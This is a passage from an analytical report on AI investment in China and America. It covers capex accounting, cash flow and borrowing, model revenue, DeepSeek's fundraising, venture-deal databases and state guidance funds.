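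Accounting rules add smaller discrepancies. Amazon's third-quarter capex is $78.7 billion with equipment acquired through finance leases and $75.8 billion without it, which explains most of the difference between Fitzgerald's total for the four American firms and the $207 billion that the Financial Times reported. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) counted $496.7 billion in purchases of property and equipment over nine months, about $18 billion less than Fitzgerald's total. Rhodium put Tencent's second-quarter capex at 59 billion yuan, while Tencent reported 52.8 billion. Each of these differences changes the ratio by less than one percentage point.

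### Rented buildings

ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space, so its capex consists mostly of servers and chips, while its landlords pay for the buildings, power equipment and cooling. Everlyn and colleagues, who track more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building, found that the company occupies roughly a fifth of the country's completed capacity.

A company that owns its data centres reports spending on both the equipment and the buildings. Alphabet, for example, spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If ByteDance's landlords spent in the same proportion, they would invest about $16 billion on top of a ByteDance budget of $29 billion, or $38 billion on top of a budget of $70 billion. That would add between 2 and 5 percentage points to China's share. The true addition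 is probably smaller, because construction is cheaper in China and some of the servers can go into existing data centres, many of which were already partly empty.

A count can include this money by adding the landlords, as Rhodium did with four of them. But GDS and VNET, the two listed in America, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba have placed since 2024, and several of the other large landlords have never been listed on any exchange. State carriers, which own about a third of national capacity and are already on Rhodium's list, account for part of the missing money. Counting the rest raises China's ratio above 17%.

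A tally of four internet companies also excludes the AI capex that the state directs, which Goldman argued is a large part of China's total.

### American leases

American companies also rent a great deal, and counting their leases would lower China's spending relative to America's. The six largest hyperscalers have about $1.2 trillion of data-centre lease commitments, according to Moody's. More than $820 billion of that is for leases that have not started.

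These commitments are not comparable with a year's capex, because the companies will pay the rent over many years. But landlords have to build a data centre before they can collect rent on it, so some of the construction behind the $820 billion is happening now. The six companies' capex includes only the part of that construction, if any, that they pay for themselves.

Meta's capex leaves out about $33 billion that other investors are paying towards data centres for Meta's use. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of these projects, which are in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

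Counting construction by landlords in both countries would therefore raise both totals, and the ratio would not change if both rose by the same percentage. ByteDance's unusual dependence on landlords suggests a larger percentage increase in China, while the size of the American leases that have not yet started suggests the reverse. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is bigger, so adding landlords only to the Chinese side, as Rhodium partly did, probably overstates China's spending relative to America's a little. But Rhodium's American figure may already include some landlords, because it covers data-centre investment in general.

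Companies also commit to buying equipment years ahead. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than the CF40 team's total for all American AI spending in 2026. These commitments count as spending in the years when Alphabet pays, so they don't affect this year's ratio, but they make a sharp fall in American spending next year less likely.

### Tencent's prepayments

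Tencent's capex far understates its AI spending. On top of capex, it made AI-related prepayments of 51 billion yuan in the second quarter and about 86 billion in the third. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that third-quarter free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing, a difference of 86 billion.

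Over the two quarters, Tencent prepaid 137 billion yuan, slightly more than its reported capex of 134 billion. Counting the prepayments would double its spending for the period and add about $20 billion to the Chinese total, raising Rhodium's ratio from 17% to nearly 20%.

Whether to add the full sum depends on what Tencent bought. A deposit on servers that Tencent will own becomes capex when the servers arrive, so adding it now would count it twice. Rent paid in advance never becomes Tencent's capex. Much of the money appears to have been rent, because Tencent recorded it under operating cash flow, where companies normally put rent and other running costs.

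Even then, any rent paid to Chinese suppliers overlaps with capex already in the total, and some of the money may be for computing that Tencent will use in later years. The prepayments raise China's ratio, but probably by less than the full three points.

### Computing abroad

Chinese companies use foreign data centres partly to get chips they cannot import. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. Their figure excludes hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators the companies rent from Western cloud providers.

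When a Chinese company leases a building in Malaysia and fills it with its own servers, its capex includes the servers but not the building. When it rents complete machines from an American cloud provider, the machines count as American investment, even though the Chinese company is using them to train or run its models.

Correcting for this would change both sides of the ratio. If $10 billion of this year's American capex paid for machines that Chinese companies rent, counting that sum as Chinese would raise China's total from $139 billion to $149 billion and lower America's from $800 billion to $790 billion. The ratio would rise from 17% to 19%. The actual amount is unknown, but any such correction would raise the ratio. The correction is appropriate if the aim is to measure the computing that each country's companies control. If the aim is to measure what they own, the machines should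 stay on the American side.

Alibaba's foreign expansion is easier to track. Its cloud division rents three data centres in Hong Kong, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026). Within a year, it plans to open more there and others in France, the Netherlands, Finland, Malaysia and the Middle East, the same report says. Alibaba's reported capex includes the servers it buys for such sites.

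America's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips may move some of this spending into Chinese capex. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering shifting up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). A company that stops renting Nvidia machines in Malaysia and buys Huawei machines at home will report higher capex, even if it has less computing power as a result.

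But Chinese chipmakers are struggling to meet demand, so companies may be unable to spend all the money they move. Three people told Reuters they expect Chinese cloud providers' AI investment to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than this year, according to Mint's *China's AI race* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. Two days earlier, an Alibaba Cloud executive had said AI capex over the next five years would far exceed 380 billion yuan.

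Rhodium's forecast of $193 billion in Chinese capex for 2027 dates from before the new rule. Fitzgerald expects the four largest American companies to spend about $1 trillion that year. If both are right, China's capex will be 19% of theirs. If Chinese capex instead stays at this year's $139 billion, the ratio will be 14%.

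## Cash flow and revenue: how the spending is paid for

Whether China's spending reaches the $193 billion that Rhodium forecasts for 2027 depends on money as well as chips. A company can pay for a data centre with cash from its existing business, by borrowing, or by selling new shares. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings or raise money from outside.

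Rhodium Group found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) in 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. For Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. These figures compare a full year with half a year, but even measured against half of the 2025 totals (85 billion yuan and about $95 billion), the Chinese companies lost all of their free cash flow and the American companies lost most of theirs.

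Adding capex back to free cash flow gives a rough estimate of the cash these businesses generate from operations. For the three Chinese firms, the half-year figure is about 190 billion yuan, or $29 billion. The five American firms spent roughly $345 billion on capex in the same six months, and adding their free cash flow brings the total to about $360 billion. The Chinese firms therefore generated about 8% as much cash from operations.

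That comparison leaves out ByteDance, which made about $50 billion in profit in 2025. Adding half of that profit raises China's share to 15%, similar to its share of capex in most counts. Profit is only a rough substitute for cash flow, but the result suggests that China's large technology firms invest about the same share of their income as America's and spend less mainly because they earn less. In the third quarter, Tencent and Google each put about 40% of their revenue into AI infrastructure, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

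### Deficits in the third quarter

Cash flow worsened quickly after June. Free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan at Alibaba and minus 69.1 billion at Tencent. Together that is a deficit of nearly 104 billion yuan, or $15.5 billion, more than six times the combined deficit of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the first half of the year. Google's free cash flow also turned negative, at minus $9.1 billion.

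Tencent's position changed the most. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent (2025) reported free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan and held 102.4 billion yuan more in cash than it owed. Its free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus 13.8 billion yuan, according to UDN's *騰訊自由現金流負3,000億 AI 建設大增侵蝕資金*. By the end of September it owed 13.7 billion yuan more than it held, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*.

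Tencent's prepayments for computing were larger than its third-quarter deficit, so the deficit probably overstates what one quarter of AI work costs. But Tencent told analysts it expects capex to stay near its current peak through 2027 and ease in 2028. Its president, Martin Lau, said nobody knows when AI products will become profitable.

Even so, Tencent is not short of money. In September 2025 it owned stakes in listed companies worth 801 billion yuan, enough to cover almost two and a half years of capex at the latest rate. The stakes may be worth less now, and Tencent could not sell them all quickly without pushing prices down. But it paid 86 billion yuan in advance for computing in a single quarter, so it probably finds chips harder to get than cash.

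Alibaba has less financial room for AI spending. Lee reports that in the second quarter its capex rose 75% from a year earlier while its net profit fell 75%. Its main shopping business is growing more slowly and faces strong competitors such as PDD. In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares to help pay for AI. The sale raised about as much as the company had spent on capex between April and June.

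Rhodium notes that all three Chinese firms are vulnerable because the shopping and advertising businesses that pay for their AI depend on Chinese households, whose spending growth is slowing.

### Bonds, loans and shares

American firms have mostly borrowed. The five in Rhodium's study raised $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. The half-year figure exceeds the $139 billion Rhodium expects China to spend on AI infrastructure this year.

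The five companies' combined free cash flow was still positive, so as a group they did not need that debt to cover the half-year's capex. Meta's free cash flow, however, fell 91% to $784 million in the second quarter. Meta, Alphabet and Oracle were borrowing ahead for multiyear plans, according to Caixin Global's account of the Moody's report. Moody's expects the American firms' large holdings of cash and securities to support heavy spending for another 12 to 24 months without serious harm to their credit.

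Chinese firms rely more on bank loans and share sales. World Journal reports that the large ones have also sold short-term investments to raise cash. ByteDance, which has no listed shares to sell, had obtained Asia's second-largest loan of 2026, The Straits Times reported in September.

Moody's gives two reasons why raising money is easier in America than in China. The American market for highly rated corporate bonds is deeper, and investors pay more for each dollar of American technology companies' profits, so those companies can raise the same sum by selling a smaller stake. But China's large cloud companies have been cautious about debt, and most still have more cash than debt. Moody's thinks they could sell more bonds abroad. Bonds have played a small role in China so far, but that doesn't prove its large companies can't borrow more.

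### What the models earn

Chinese AI models earn about $10.7 billion a year, a tenth of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Rhodium's figure is annual recurring revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, so it is useful for fast-growing companies but unreliable if customers leave. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) attributes about $4 billion to ByteDance, $2.4 billion to Alibaba and $1.6 billion to Zhipu, which leaves $2.7 billion for all the others.

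In late November, Stan (2026) still used the $10.7 billion figure in *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*. The figure is probably too low by now, because Zhipu's revenue alone grew twentyfold between January and August.

Chinese model revenue covers just under 8% of China's AI capex this year. In America, revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic alone covers 13% of Rhodium's capex figure of $800 billion. The two companies earn ten times as much as Chinese models, but America also spends almost six times as much as China, so the difference in coverage is much smaller than the difference in revenue. Including the AI sales of Google and other American companies would widen the difference in coverage.

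Neither percentage measures the return on the investment, since servers last for several years and companies also use them to improve other products. Tencent's cloud revenue rose 35% in the third quarter, and its advertising revenue rose 19%. UDN attributes much of the advertising growth to AI that places advertisements more effectively. A count of model revenue would include little or none of the advertising gain.

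Chinese models' lower prices explain a good part of the revenue gap. Expansión, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that a task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on a Chinese model, $1 to $2 on OpenAI's top models, and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's Claude.

Many Chinese labs also release their models openly, so other companies can download them and run them on their own machines. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that DeepSeek earns nothing from companies that do this. DeepSeek earns money only when customers pay to use the models on its servers. Moonshot has discussed revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to recover some of the income it loses this way.

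### How low revenue limits fundraising

A lender gets back only the loan and interest, however successful the borrower becomes, so it wants to see steady income that will cover the payments. An AI lab with small sales and large computing bills can't offer that. It has to sell shares to investors who will accept the risk in return for part of any future profit.

Low revenue also means that a lab has to sell a larger share of the company to raise the same amount. Investors value Chinese model makers on their recurring revenue, and at far less than American labs such as Anthropic, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). If investors valued every lab at 20 times its revenue, a lab with revenue of $1 billion would be worth $20 billion and would have to give new investors about 9% of the company to raise $2 billion. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would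 have to give up about 1%.

Falling share prices have made it harder for Chinese AI companies to raise money by selling shares. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax have dropped to roughly a tenth of their highs, City News Service reports, so each company would have to issue about ten times as many shares as at the peak to raise the same amount. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and late November. Four leading Chinese labs raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, but most of that period came before the decline.

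Chinese labs buy little of the country's computing equipment themselves, but they are important customers of the companies that do. If the labs can't raise money, they will rent less from Alibaba and the other cloud companies, which will have less reason to build. American labs also depend on investors' confidence. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within days of its record stock market listing.

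### What DeepSeek could not afford

The best-known account of a Chinese lab's money problems comes from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and prospective investors. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek could not afford to train models as large as the biggest ones. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was genuine, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), and Bloomberg had not verified it either.

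Liang compared models by their active parameters, the numbers a model uses to process each piece of text. According to the extracts in ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Chinese models had tens of billions, while the biggest model had about 800 billion. Liang estimated that training a model of that size would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 accelerators or 200,000 from Huawei's 950 series, not counting the computing needed for research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 accelerators from an older Nvidia generation.

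Carpinelli and colleagues calculated a cost of $4.5 million for a rack of 72 accelerators. At that price, 50,000 accelerators would cost about $3.1 billion. DeepSeek had relied on money from Liang's hedge fund until June. That month it closed its first outside funding round, which raised $7 billion, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. That was more than twice the estimated cost of the hardware.

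DeepSeek paused a second funding round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of the remarks. By September it was close to raising about 50 billion yuan more and planned a model with 8 trillion parameters, five times as many as its largest existing model, according to Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026). If the new model also uses 3% of its parameters at a time, about 240 billion will be active, less than a third of the 800 billion Liang mentioned.

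Stan's article quoted the remark about cost in November, but Liang made it before most of this money arrived. DeepSeek can now probably afford the hardware, though export controls keep it from buying GB300s and Huawei's production is limited. Liang told the investors that ideally DeepSeek would spend their money on chips within six months.

The transcript is less clear about other costs. Liang said DeepSeek could not pay for as much high-quality data labelling as American labs because the work costs about the same in both countries, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Later in the meeting, he said time mattered more than money for this work.

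DeepSeek also chooses to charge less than it could. Liang said its prices would recover the cost of new equipment in ten months, and that a company trying to maximise profit would charge more because demand would hardly fall. He hoped for business revenue of a few hundred million dollars this year and thought $1 billion would be enough to turn DeepSeek's cash flow positive.

### The ratio in 2027

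Moody's expects the six largest American hyperscalers to spend close to $1 trillion in 2027, about as much as Fitzgerald expects the four largest to spend. Rhodium's forecast for China is 19% of that amount, up from 18% this year. With Moody's own forecast for China, the ratio would be 14–17%.

| Forecast for China | China in 2027 ($bn) | Share of $1 trillion | Growth needed from $139bn in 2026 |
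|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium | 193 | 19% | 39% |
| Moody's, top of range | 165 | 17% | 19% |
| Moody's, bottom of range | 140 | 14% | 1% |

The companies' accounts show that cash flow has fallen sharply in both countries and that American firms have borrowed heavily, but not how much anyone will spend next year. Rhodium based its forecast on the companies' spending plans and published it in September, before the third-quarter deficits and the November rule on remote access to chips. The companies can carry out their plans only if Chinese firms can get the chips and investors keep supplying money.

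Growth of 39% is easier to reach than it sounds because spending rose so much during 2026. If Tencent keeps its capex at the third-quarter level through the end of 2027, as it expects to, its annual total will rise by about 32%. But for China as a whole, Rhodium's forecast requires another $54 billion, more than five times what Alibaba raised from its share sale.

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks finance will probably limit China more than chips will in the long run. That is plausible for the labs, which depend on a weak stock market. For the largest companies, chips look like the tighter limit in 2027, because Tencent has valuable investments it can sell and most of its competitors can still borrow. The ratio will probably be somewhat below 19%, mainly because the new rule makes advanced chips harder to get.

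The American forecast also depends on investors. JPMorgan expects large AI companies worldwide to sell $450 billion of highly rated bonds next year, up from $368 billion this year, according to City News Service. It also expects growth in global AI capex to slow sharply after 2027, and quarterly spending may stop rising by early 2028. If American companies cut back first, China's share will rise even if China spends no more. But if both countries spend what Rhodium and Moody's expect in 2027, the gap between them will widen from about $646 billion to $807 billion.

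## Venture deals and state funds

The gap between the two countries is widest when measured by the money that private companies raise from investors. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese ones raised $12.4 billion, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That is a ratio of 23 to 1, while most forecasts of capital expenditure for 2026 put the ratio between 5 to 1 and 8 to 1.

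The ratio of 23 to 1 is for 2025, an exceptional year, and the gap was much smaller before then. Private AI investment rose 160% in America that year and 32% in China, which implies about $110 billion and $9.4 billion in 2024, or 12 to 1. From 2013 to 2025, American companies raised $757 billion and Chinese companies $132 billion, a ratio of less than 6 to 1.

### How deal databases work

Stanford HAI's figures come from Quid, which keeps an investment database. Such firms collect announcements, filings and news reports of share sales, and record each deal's company, date, amount and investors. They then decide which companies count as AI companies and add up the amounts by country. The private investment total covers deals such as venture capital and private equity in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

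The compilers of private investment figures count sales of shares, so they leave out capex that a company pays for from its own profits. This omits far more American spending than Chinese spending in dollars, but it still makes China look weaker, because China is proportionally much closer to America in capex than in private investment.

A company also drops out of the count when it lists on a stock exchange. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a study by the data company PitchBook, reports that Zhipu, MiniMax and two Chinese chip designers listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026 and raised $2.4 billion between them. Stanford HAI counts such sales separately, as public offerings. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their record sums while still private, so all of that money counts. Anthropic has now listed too, so its future share sales will no longer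 count as private investment, and the measured American lead will shrink even if the company's spending stays the same.

### The largest rounds

OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised together. Deals of more than $1 billion dominate the totals, although Quid recorded only 28 of them among 5,505 deals worldwide that year. The five largest brought in nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the world's AI venture funding, according to the OECD brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The average deal was worth $35.8 million and the median only $5 million.

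The concentration increased in early 2026. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported that start-ups in all industries raised $330.9 billion worldwide in the first quarter, with ten rounds accounting for more than $206 billion of it. OpenAI's round alone was $122 billion.

A few giant rounds explain only part of the gap. Without OpenAI's $40 billion and the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2025, the American total for that year would be $233 billion, still 19 times China's. Quid also recorded 1,953 newly funded AI companies in America and 161 in China, a ratio of 12 to 1.

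Quid's count of newly funded Chinese companies is less reliable than its dollar total. Worldwide, Quid recorded about 1.6 deals per newly funded company. At that ratio, its Chinese count would imply roughly 250 deals, but PitchBook recorded 1,013. PitchBook's dollar total for China in 2025 was still slightly lower than Quid's, at $10.5 billion. Quid probably misses hundreds of Chinese deals that are too small to add much to the total.

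### Why the databases disagree

The OECD, using data from the research firm Preqin, put AI venture capital in 2025 at $194 billion for American companies and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of 14 to 1 compared with Stanford HAI's 23 to 1. The two Chinese figures are close, but the American figures differ by $92 billion. This is probably partly because the OECD counted only venture capital, while Stanford HAI included private equity. The OECD also took its data in early January 2026, and compilers often add deals, especially small ones, after the year has ended.

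The OECD also sorted the money by the investor's country instead of the company's. American investors put $124 billion into AI companies at home and abroad, and Chinese investors put in $17.2 billion, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The ratio by company is higher, at 14 to 1, because American AI companies take in a great deal of foreign money, while Chinese investors put more into AI than Chinese AI companies receive. The 14 to 1 ratio is the better measure of the money available to each country's AI companies.

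Even estimates of the total venture market differ. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion worldwide (National Law Review, *Q3 2026*), KPMG $170.9 billion (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Venture Capitals*, 2026), and CB Insights $187.2 billion (Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026). CB Insights' list of the quarter's largest European deals includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

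Deciding which companies count as AI companies is harder still. PitchBook's largest Chinese AI deals since 2023 include $2 billion for Rokid, which makes smart glasses, and $1.5 billion for Avatr, which makes electric cars. Robot makers matter more, because leaving them out makes the Chinese total much lower. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (July 2026) gives a funding figure for "embodied AI", which mainly means robots, that exceeds Stanford HAI's total for all Chinese AI in 2025.

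Some entries are doubtful. PitchBook lists a $700 million venture deal for DeepSeek in August 2025, ten months before the company closed what news reports called its first outside funding round. The deal may be money from the founder's own hedge fund, or a mistake. The entry makes up almost 7% of PitchBook's Chinese total for the year.

### Chinese funding in 2026

Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *China's AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter*. The figure, from the Beijing research firm Zero2IPO, was 185% higher than a year earlier and exceeds Stanford HAI's total for all of 2025.

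The difference comes partly from growth and partly from method. An increase of 185% implies that Zero2IPO counted about 39 billion yuan (more than $5 billion) in the first quarter of 2025, which is over 40% of what Quid recorded for the full year. PitchBook's figure for 2026, $9.1 billion up to 12 April, is also well below Zero2IPO's. Zero2IPO tracks private equity as well as venture capital and, as a Chinese firm, is likely to learn of more deals between Chinese companies and Chinese funds.

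Chinese AI companies had raised over 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) by the middle of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to ITjuzi data reported in *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (Hu, 2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the city's AI companies raised more than 95 billion yuan, over 30% of the national total. This implies a national total of no more than about 317 billion yuan, which is consistent with ITjuzi's figure, but it is weak confirmation because the city may have used ITjuzi's data.

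America's funding also jumped. PitchBook counted $255.5 billion of AI investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than the $254.4 billion for all of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. Lee notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised about $172 billion of that. This was 11 times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups raised by Zero2IPO's count, and 19 times as much by PitchBook's.

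No single source gives both countries' AI funding for the first half of the year, so this rough estimate combines several. CB Insights figures reported by Kommersant imply that AI companies raised $392 billion worldwide between January and June. American companies took 75% of the world total in 2025 by the OECD's count and 83% by Stanford HAI's. If their share was 80% in those six months, they raised about $314 billion, seven times ITjuzi's figure for China.

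This comparison uses a Western count of American funding and a Chinese count of Chinese funding, which makes China's funding look larger relative to America's. In the first quarter, PitchBook recorded only 56% as much Chinese funding as Zero2IPO. If the same were true for the half-year, the Chinese total would be $25 billion and the ratio would be between 12 and 13 to 1, still far below 23 to 1.

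The American labs raised less in the third quarter, when the largest AI round was OpenAI's $10 billion. Venture investment in all industries came to $98.4 billion in America and $27.2 billion in China, or 3.6 to 1. AI makes up a larger share of venture investment in America, so the ratio for AI alone must be higher. If AI made up 60% of the American total and 38% of the Chinese one, as it did in PitchBook's data for early 2026, the ratio would be just under 6 to 1. The 60% is close to AI's share of venture capital worldwide in 2025.

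| What the compilers counted | Period | US ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| Venture capital received by AI companies (OECD) | 2025 | 194 | 13.9 | 14 |
| AI venture capital by investor's country (OECD) | 2025 | 124 | 17.2 | 7 |
| AI funding (estimate from CB Insights and ITjuzi) | First half of 2026 | 314 | 44.7 | 7 |
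| Venture capital in all industries (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος) | Third quarter of 2026 | 98.4 | 27.2 | 3.6 |
| Private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 |

China's largest deal of the year came after all these counts were made. In October DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), twice its original target, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. That round alone exceeds every Western count of Chinese AI funding for all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion since their founding.

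### How a guidance fund works

Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors in DeepSeek's funding round, and the state backs many of the others, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. In China, private and public investment are often hard to tell apart.

Foreign investors used to supply much of China's venture funding. Deals that involved them accounted for 54.8% of it in 2018 but about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Wang attributes the decline to rising tensions with America and, towards the end, to American limits on investing in Chinese technology. The state, meanwhile, has taken on a larger role. Tng and George counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025.

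Much of this money passes through government guidance funds. A city, province or ministry sets up a fund with tax revenue or income from selling land, and state-owned companies and banks add more. The managers buy shares in companies in favoured industries or put the money into other venture funds, which choose the companies. Local governments run many of the funds and often require them to invest nearby. The funds aim to make a profit, so their investments are not ordinary subsidies, although a fund may accept a poor return if the investment brings a factory to the area.

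Suppose a city puts 1 billion yuan into a venture fund and private partners add 2 billion. The fund spends 300 million yuan on shares in a robot maker, so 100 million of the city's money reaches the company. If a deal database records the full 300 million and a study of state money records the city's 100 million, adding the two figures counts the city's money twice.

### The $912 billion

The best-known estimate of what these funds have invested is $912 billion. Martin Beraja and three other economists produced it by using business registrations and Chinese deal databases, including Zero2IPO's, to trace money from 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate funds. They linked more than 90% of it to particular companies, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy.

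The funds have already invested this money, so the figure is firmer than most for Chinese state support. But it covers all strategic industries. SCCEI puts AI's share at 23%, or about $210 billion, while Stanford HAI, citing the same research, puts it at 20%, or $184 billion. The economists identified AI companies by searching company registrations for keywords, so a longer or shorter list would change the total. Companies can also describe themselves as AI businesses to attract this money.

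The annual estimate also depends on the period used. SCCEI describes the $912 billion as a decade's investment, but the underlying data run from 2000 to 2023. The AI share comes to $18–21 billion a year if spread over ten years, or $8–9 billion if spread over 24. Local governments created most of their funds after 2013, so the higher range is probably closer for recent years. They created an average of 238 new funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but only 115 a year since 2019.

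State and private investors often back the same companies. Beraja and colleagues found 4,115 AI companies with both kinds of investor, and in 71% of them the government fund invested first. They think private investors treat the government's choice as a good sign, especially when little is known about a company's business. If that is right, some of China's private AI investment depends on public money that Stanford HAI's total leaves out.

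The economists also found that government funds chose weaker companies than private investors did, judging by how much software the companies had produced. Those companies then grew faster but still produced less software in total. A dollar of state money may therefore buy less AI than a dollar of private money. SCCEI considers it unclear whether the results justify the cost.

### The national AI fund

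Lee reports that in 2025 China set up the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). All of it is meant for AI, unlike the money in most guidance funds. If the managers invested the total evenly over five years, they would spend $1.8 billion a year, about 1% of the CF40 team's estimate of China's AI capex for 2026.

The state funds have begun to invest. Yicai lists the national fund among the investors in robotics companies. The fund also put about 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside round in June, according to Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round*. That was around 2% of the $7 billion DeepSeek raised. Liang reportedly put in about 20 billion yuan, more than 40% of the round. The national fund's approval may have mattered more to other investors than its money did.

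China has announced larger funds with a wider purpose. Stanford HAI lists one from March 2025 worth $138 billion, for investment in AI and other advanced technologies. That figure is not directly comparable with America's $285.9 billion, because it is an announced total for several industries, while the American figure covers one year's completed deals in AI.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The largest figure for Chinese state spending, about 2 trillion yuan over five years for a nationwide network of AI data centres, is also the least certain. In 2026 the authorities were reportedly considering this investment but had not settled the details, so none of it can safely be included in a total for this year.

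At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 2 trillion yuan is about $300 billion, or $60 billion (400 billion yuan) a year. That is less than Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but it would raise Rhodium's forecast for China this year, 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), by 43%.

Rhodium's total may already include much of the plan's spending, because it covers the state telecom carriers, which are likely builders. It doesn't give the carriers' share. Subtracting about 495 billion yuan for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and ByteDance's lower reported budget of 200 billion, from the total leaves roughly 240 billion yuan for the carriers, Huawei, the labs and the data-centre landlords. This estimate is rough because the 495 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI.

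If the network absorbed all of that 240 billion yuan a year, the government would still need 160 billion yuan, or about $24 billion, in new money. The next table adds different amounts of new spending to Rhodium's total for China and compares each result with its $800 billion figure for America.

| Part of the plan already in companies' budgets | New spending per year ($bn) | China's total ($bn) | Share of $800bn |
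|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 199 | 25% |
| 240 billion yuan a year | 24 | 163 | 20% |
| All of it | 0 | 139 | 17% |

The first row is unlikely, because the government would probably direct some of the carriers' existing spending to the national network, and projects under the plan would compete with private companies for the same scarce chips. The last row is also unlikely, because the sum is larger than the carriers could cover from their present budgets. An increase of a few percentage points is more plausible, and it would come in later years, when American spending will probably be higher too.

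The government could also pay for the network through guidance funds or the 800-billion-yuan financing programme that Zhang suggested using for computing networks. A total that already includes the cost of the data centres should leave out this funding to avoid counting the same money twice. Lee adds that state money can't guarantee customers, and a network that the government builds ahead of demand may go partly unused.

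### American public money

America's government also spends on AI, but much less than its companies do. According to Stanford HAI, federal agencies committed about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. Of the 2024 total, $5.05 billion went to research grants, $690 million to ordinary contracts, and $120 million to a more flexible kind of agreement that the military often uses for new technology.

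The money goes mainly to science and defence. The health department and the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, each provided about 40% of the grants in 2024, and the Department of Defense accounted for 74% of contracts and flexible agreements. The count relies on public procurement records, so it probably misses secret military and intelligence work. Lee cites a separate figure of about $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts up to March 2026, from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. That is almost twice the $3.9 billion that Stanford HAI counted for 2013–24, and the later end date may not explain the whole difference.

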